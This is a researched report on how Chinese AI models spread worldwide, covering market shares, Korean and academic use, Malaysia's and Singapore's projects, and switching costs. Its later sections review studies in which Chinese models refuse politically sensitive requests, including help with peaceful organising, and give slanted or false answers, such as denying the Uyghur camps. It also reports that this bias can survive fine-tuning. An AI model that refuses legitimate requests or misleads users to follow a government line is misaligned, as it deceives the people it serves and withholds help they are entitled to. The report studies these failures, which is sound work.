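The main estimates that cover poor countries are about chatbots. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services are restricted or hard to get in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. The share was about 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria and between 11% and 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer. *Microsoft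 warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) gives higher figures from Microsoft's research, 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. It is unclear why the figures differ.

DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card. Huawei and other partners promoted it in Africa, partly through telecoms companies. In many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers, the AP reported, so some of its users may never have compared it with ChatGPT.

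Microsoft's estimates for Africa are rough. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains that the company counts visits to AI websites from Windows computers, then scales the result up to include phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This method cannot directly detect the use of an app that came with a Huawei phone. In the paper's mid-2025 data, Ethiopia and Uganda had too little traffic for separate estimates, so both received an average for East Africa. Data for Russia and Iran were also limited.

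Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. He thought cost pushed Africans towards open models, but he named Llama and African models as well as Chinese ones. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject. Its president, Brad Smith, said that private money alone could not compete with subsidised Chinese companies in Africa and called for development banks to help pay for data centres.

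The number of people involved is also small. Misra and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of working-age people in East Africa used AI in the first half of 2025. At that rate, even if DeepSeek had 18% of the Ethiopian market, its users would be only about 1% of working-age Ethiopians. Use is growing slowly, and most of the Global South's future users have yet to choose a chatbot. In the second quarter of 2026, use reached 16.2% across the Global South, compared with 28.8% in the Global North, according to Microsoft figures reported in *微软报告* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026).

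Chatbot use is also a poor measure of open-weight use. A student in Harare using DeepSeek's app would notice no difference if the company had never published its weights. DeepSeek has more control over how that student uses its model than over how someone uses a downloaded copy, but the student can easily switch to another chatbot.

### South Korean developers and the world's scientists

South Korea shows how different chatbot use and open-weight use can be. Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek there, yet South Korean developers build on Chinese models more than on any others. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, examined 1,845 derivative models that Korea-linked accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*). Chinese models, nearly all of them Qwen, were the base for 49.3%, up from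 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. American models were the base for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%.

Li and Tang (李 and 唐, 2026) report in *韩智库报告* that none of the 102 companies surveyed in Choi's study said they used Chinese AI services, although 14 of 57 individual developers' code repositories involved Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told them that the two findings were compatible, because Hugging Face shows what developers choose while company surveys reflect formal purchasing and compliance. Some managers may also not know what their software contains, or not want to say. Chinese models' half share of new derivatives therefore doesn't show that they account for half of business use.

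*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for research that used language models, either as tools or as the subject of study. Papers that used a single model family are the most informative, because the researchers had to pick one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, and 61% of those used a Chinese one, so Chinese open models accounted for about 27% of single-family papers.

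But the rate varied widely with authors' links to China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, half their 18.5% chance of using some other open model. These numbers are approximate because authors' institutions were often missing from the data, especially for recent papers that used Qwen. Still, 9.2% is a big increase from 0.3% in 2023. Chinese users probably raise China's share of downloads in the same way, since Hugging Face also finds that people tend to use models from their own region.

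### Why businesses choose Chinese models

Price is the reason businesses give most often. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. An official at a South Korean start-up told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for high-traffic services, where running costs matter most.

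The saving is smaller than price lists suggest. Ma reports that in Choi's study, Chinese models' output cost about one thirty-fourth as much per token as that of top-tier models, but running a full set of benchmark tests cost about a quarter as much. This is probably because the Chinese models needed many more tokens to do the same work. If so, OpenRouter's token counts also overstate how much work Chinese models do.

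Businesses also want models they can change. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 much further. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, also gives adaptability as a reason for the models' appeal in South Korea. Developers there can take a Qwen model that already handles many languages, train it on Korean text, and choose a size that suits their hardware.

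Open weights also let a company control where its data goes. Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025, according to the AP story on ClickOrlando. Liang (2026) reports in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* that by June 2026 the company was considering a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 for Copilot Cowork, its AI tool for businesses, as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two decisions are consistent if Microsoft runs the model on its own servers.

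Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80% of start-ups using open models used Chinese ones. He later clarified that only 20% to 30% of start-ups used open models at all, so by his figures roughly a fifth of all start-ups used Chinese ones.

An American or European model could meet all of these needs if it were cheap and good enough. But Li and Tang report that some people in South Korea's AI industry worry about being locked in to one supplier, because some Chinese companies provide both the model and the cloud service it runs on. A change in licence terms or a decision to stop publishing new versions could then disrupt a customer's business.

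### What Chinese labs earn abroad

Chinese labs have so far earned little from foreign use relative to its volume. Downloads bring in nothing directly, and before Kimi K3 foreign hosts usually paid the labs nothing either. In November, when Chinese models led OpenRouter's ranking for a thirtieth week, Yicai Global listed "Monetization Remains Weak" among the keywords for its report on OpenRouter.

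MiniMax has published some of the clearest figures, because it had to disclose its accounts before listing in Hong Kong. It earned revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China. Most came from consumer apps, such as the companion chatbot Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, and much less from developers paying for its models. Moonshot's recurring revenue of more than $100 million a year includes sales in China. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek publishes full accounts, so it is unclear how much they earn abroad or whether Kimi K3's hosting fees have made much difference.

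## Global South projects, dependence and censorship

Chinese AI companies may be hard to replace in a country even if they earn little there. South-East Asia is a good place to look for such dependence, because Chinese and American companies compete hard for customers there. The Wire China reports that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 cloud "availability zones" (separate clusters of data centres) in the region, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

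### Malaysia's one-day national system

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale". Malaysia would have 3,000 of the chips by 2026, and DeepSeek would supply a model. Teo called the launch "a national declaration" and warned against relying on infrastructure governed by other countries' laws, according to Domino Theory's *Malaysia's retraction of support for Huawei-powered sovereign AI project*.

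The system was much more modest than the one described in the speech. Developing Telecoms reported that it started with eight Ascend chips. Two private companies, Skyvast of Malaysia and Leadyo of China, planned to add the rest. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* puts the price at US$160 million in its headline.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning chips, software and models together. Teo's office then withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). On 21 May the trade ministry called the project a private initiative outside any agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei,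 says ministry* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. It is therefore unclear how Skyvast got the first eight.

Sharma links the reversal to American pressure. The Malaysian government never confirmed this, but it had a lot to lose. The US Commerce Department had just warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, and Malaysia was negotiating with Washington over tariffs and access to American chips. Domino Theory lists investments in Malaysia by Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that add up to about $21 billion, roughly 130 times the cost of Skyvast's project. Poor coordination may also have contributed. The trade ministry said the government had not reviewed the project, and Lee Chee Leong of the University of Malaya told The Wire China that some Malaysian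 ministries promote AI while others try to regulate it.

If Washington did force the reversal, its leverage came from chips and investment. It had no such leverage over DeepSeek's model, because any Malaysian company could still download the weights for free and run them on Nvidia chips.

Malaysia has since kept working with both the United States and China, though more openly with the United States. Its 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building AI infrastructure and training programmes, and mentions no Chinese company. The digital ministry is giving government workers more of Google's AI products. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, said that a signed agreement with Alibaba or Huawei would attract unwelcome American attention. Yet the government of Guangxi, a Chinese region, has put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into an AI centre near Kuala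 Lumpur with a Malaysian company, Zetrix. YTL AI Labs, part of a Malaysian conglomerate, chose to train its own model family, Ilmu, on Nvidia chips, while learning from Chinese labs' published research.

### Singapore keeps two bases

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. Singapore is rich, but the models also serve its poorer neighbours and are trained in languages including Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino and Vietnamese. SEA-LION is one of two model families in a S$70 million national programme, according to Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

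In late 2025 AI Singapore released version 4 of SEA-LION on two base models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* explains that the team chose Gemma partly because it could handle images and already split the region's languages into tokens well. The team trained that version on Google's cloud with help from Google's engineers, and Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version. The headline of TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstates the change, because version 4 also uses Gemma and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts variants on four bases, including Meta's Llama.

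Retraining on a new base takes much less work than building a model from scratch. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, TechNode reported, and the Singaporean version received another 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, less than 0.3% of that amount. AI Singapore can reuse its regional data and tests with any base. If it switched, it would lose some of the tuning done for a particular model, such as the changes by Google engineers that nearly doubled the speed of each training step for Gemma 3.

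In May 2026, AI Singapore continued to mix American and Chinese base models, a practice Sharma suggests watching. Team member Montalan (2026) announced that it had released version 4.5 of SEA-LION on both Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. But the Gemma model was far smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was also trained on the outputs of a larger Qwen model, according to AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. Google offered a Gemma 4 model of similar size, with 31 billion parameters, so AI Singapore's choice looks more like a preference for Qwen than dependence on it.

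### Indonesia, India and Africa

Indonesia's government has planned its own version of DeepSeek for public and private use, according to Global Voices' *DeepSeek and the digital battleground*. Christian Guntur Lebang of the Jakarta think tank Lab45 told The Wire China that Indonesian developers think Anthropic's Claude is better but "will always pick the cheapest one". Lebang estimates that fewer than 10% of Indonesian technology companies use AI.

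Free offers have not changed habits much. Alibaba gave the Indonesian researcher Damar Juniarto free Qwen training and tokens, but Juniarto found that students at ten universities mainly used ChatGPT and none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily. An employee of a large Chinese technology company compared the company's AI efforts in Indonesia to "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot".

Chinese cloud companies have done better. GoTo, one of Indonesia's largest technology companies, has moved half its infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud, Computer Weekly reported. But the open models may not be attracting such customers. A Huawei reseller in Jakarta has signed up 60 to 80 cloud clients, but only ten have shown interest in AI models. One reseller is a small sample, but its experience does not fit Sharma's account that free models help sell everything else.

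India's plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers would keep Indian data in the country and leave India free to change models. In Africa, where "sovereign" AI projects rely heavily on American support, China is seeking political commitments as well as customers. According to Colville, Yang and colleagues in *Guided Intelligence*, Chinese and African leaders agreed a plan in September 2024 that offered help with AI in return for the African Union's support for China's approach to AI security. The plan is evidence of Beijing's aims, but not of which models Africans use.

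Global Voices reports that the governments of Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from official devices over security concerns and doubts about how it handles personal data. These bans do not stop private developers from building on Chinese open-weight models, as many in South Korea do.

### What switching would take

Companies seldom publish what it would cost them to switch models, but you can infer how much work it would take from the products they use. Alteredverse, a Singaporean start-up, for example, makes virtual characters with Qwen because its engineers think it gives the characters more personality than Meta's models do. It writes its software with Claude, and estimates that using Alibaba's servers has cut its costs by 70% to 80%.

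| Adopter | Chinese products | Work needed to switch | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore | Qwen as one of several bases | Retrain with its own data, repeat the tests and retune the training software | Shallow |
| Alteredverse | Qwen and Alibaba's servers | Test new characters, move servers and probably pay more | Shallow for the model, moderate for the cloud |
| GoTo | Alibaba Cloud for half its infrastructure | Move data and software, retrain staff and settle contracts | Moderate to deep |
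| Skyvast, as planned | DeepSeek and 3,000 Ascend chips | Replace the model quickly, but buy new chips and adapt software and skills to them | Shallow for the model, deep for the chips |

In every case, the model is the easiest part to replace. Dependence on cloud services and chips is deeper, and it benefits American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

### Filters and trained-in answers

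Whether Carnegie's worry about subtly slanted answers applies to a downloaded model depends on how the lab controls what the model says.

China's 2023 rules require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before launch, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A company can use a separate filter program to block questions or delete answers, but this runs on the company's servers and does not come with the downloaded model. The company can also train the model itself to refuse certain questions or give the official answer, and every copy will then do the same.

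DeepSeek seems to use both methods. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed from a mostly Western group of models, but the version hosted by Amazon did not, which suggests that a filter or some other feature of the hosting made the difference. Other research found bias in the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity, which a filter outside the model could not produce, in both R1 and Qwen3. The researchers associate this pattern with support for Chinese government positions.

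*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that these restrictions are political. The study gave models identical requests for help with political activity, changing only where the activity took place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country, and the gap appeared even among open-weight models. Chinese models also tended to refuse to help organise peaceful rallies in support of the government, which fits earlier findings that Chinese censors worry more about people organising than about criticism. An activist planning a march in Nairobi should therefore meet fewer refusals than one planning a march in Beijing.

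### How often the models censor

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baichuan, another Chinese model, 60%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

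The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but for most questions the model's origin mattered more than the language. Three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, and the study was not designed to separate the effects of filters from those of training.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found much bigger differences between languages. In November 2025 it measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that models' answers agreed with. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic results matter more than the Chinese one for most people in Latin America and the Arab world. CAISI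 did not test Swahili, Hindi or Indonesian.

Its results may also be out of date. In August 2026, weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also found little propaganda in English. It appeared in one of R1's 1,200 answers and two of the 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Chinese, R1 gave about 1.5 times as many propagandistic answers as o3-mini-high.

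NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports much higher rates because it asks about false claims that Beijing promotes. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time across English and Mandarin. A year later, seven chatbots failed to debunk ten such claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). These audits tested chatbots, so filters on the hosted services may have affected the results. They show more about what happens when a user asks about Taiwan than about how often an ordinary user encounters propaganda.

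Western models also avoid some political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Google's Gemini app refused questions about political figures more than any other Western model tested. A high refusal rate alone is therefore poor evidence of Chinese censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) instead compared how willingly 19 models handled ordinary political claims and 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten models treated the two groups much alike, but the researchers attributed part of two Chinese labs' low scores to censorship. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and Chen, 2025) found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

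Counting refusals also misses fluent but slanted answers. Colville and colleagues, whose study received funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, looked for what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion, such as choosing facts that reflect well on the government. They found examples in models from all ten companies they tested, and some Qwen models gave slanted answers in English that did not appear in other languages. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common such answers are.

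### What survives further training

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the bias. *Guided Intelligence* found that, of the ten companies it covered, those that had built on Chinese models struggled to remove official narratives. One case is NurAI, a collaboration between DeepSeek and Zetrix. Zetrix promotes it as the first AI to follow Islamic law, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister launched it in August 2025. The Wire China reported that when asked about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, NurAI gave answers in line with Beijing's justifications. It is unclear whether NurAI inherited those answers from DeepSeek or whether Zetrix, which runs an AI centre with a Chinese provincial government, wanted them.

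Developers can also add censorship of their own. Colville and colleagues point to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local versions of Chinese models suppressed human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, including a government that wants a chatbot to follow its line.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more reassuring result from the American company CTGT. The company trained a model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that evidence showed they existed.

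This conflicts with Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1 passed on its censorship. The training material may explain the difference, since examples about finance would rarely include official views on Xinjiang. CTGT also tested only one pair of models, and it sells models made by the same method. Its result is weaker evidence about products like NurAI or SEA-LION if they start from a Chinese model's own weights. AI Singapore lists tests of translation, reasoning, cultural knowledge and toxicity for its latest Qwen version, but none of answers about Chinese politics.

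For many products, the bias would make little difference even if it remained. A coding tool or an app that advises farmers on maize pests will seldom need to discuss Taiwan. The risk is greater in products that summarise news, teach history or draft political material. The bias could also affect some business uses. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, said financial firms worry about how a model with inherited censorship would describe risk in China's property market.

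### Do users change their opinion of China?

No published study appears to have measured whether using a Chinese model changes people's opinion of China. The closest experiment is by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot described as either American or Chinese, which argued against each person's view on government surveillance or social media. People who were told it was Chinese trusted its intentions less beforehand, but they changed their minds about as much as those who were told it was American. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o in both cases, so the experiment tested the effect of a Chinese label, not of a Chinese model's answers.

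*Foreign influencer operations* (2026) randomly assigned people to watch TikTok videos from Chinese state media, pro-China influencers or accounts unrelated to China, then asked how favourably they viewed China, its economy and its political system. It also cites a survey experiment in 19 countries in which watching CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, changed attitudes towards China. Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI models by giving students in Lagos or Jakarta either Qwen or an American model for a school term, then asking them the same questions.
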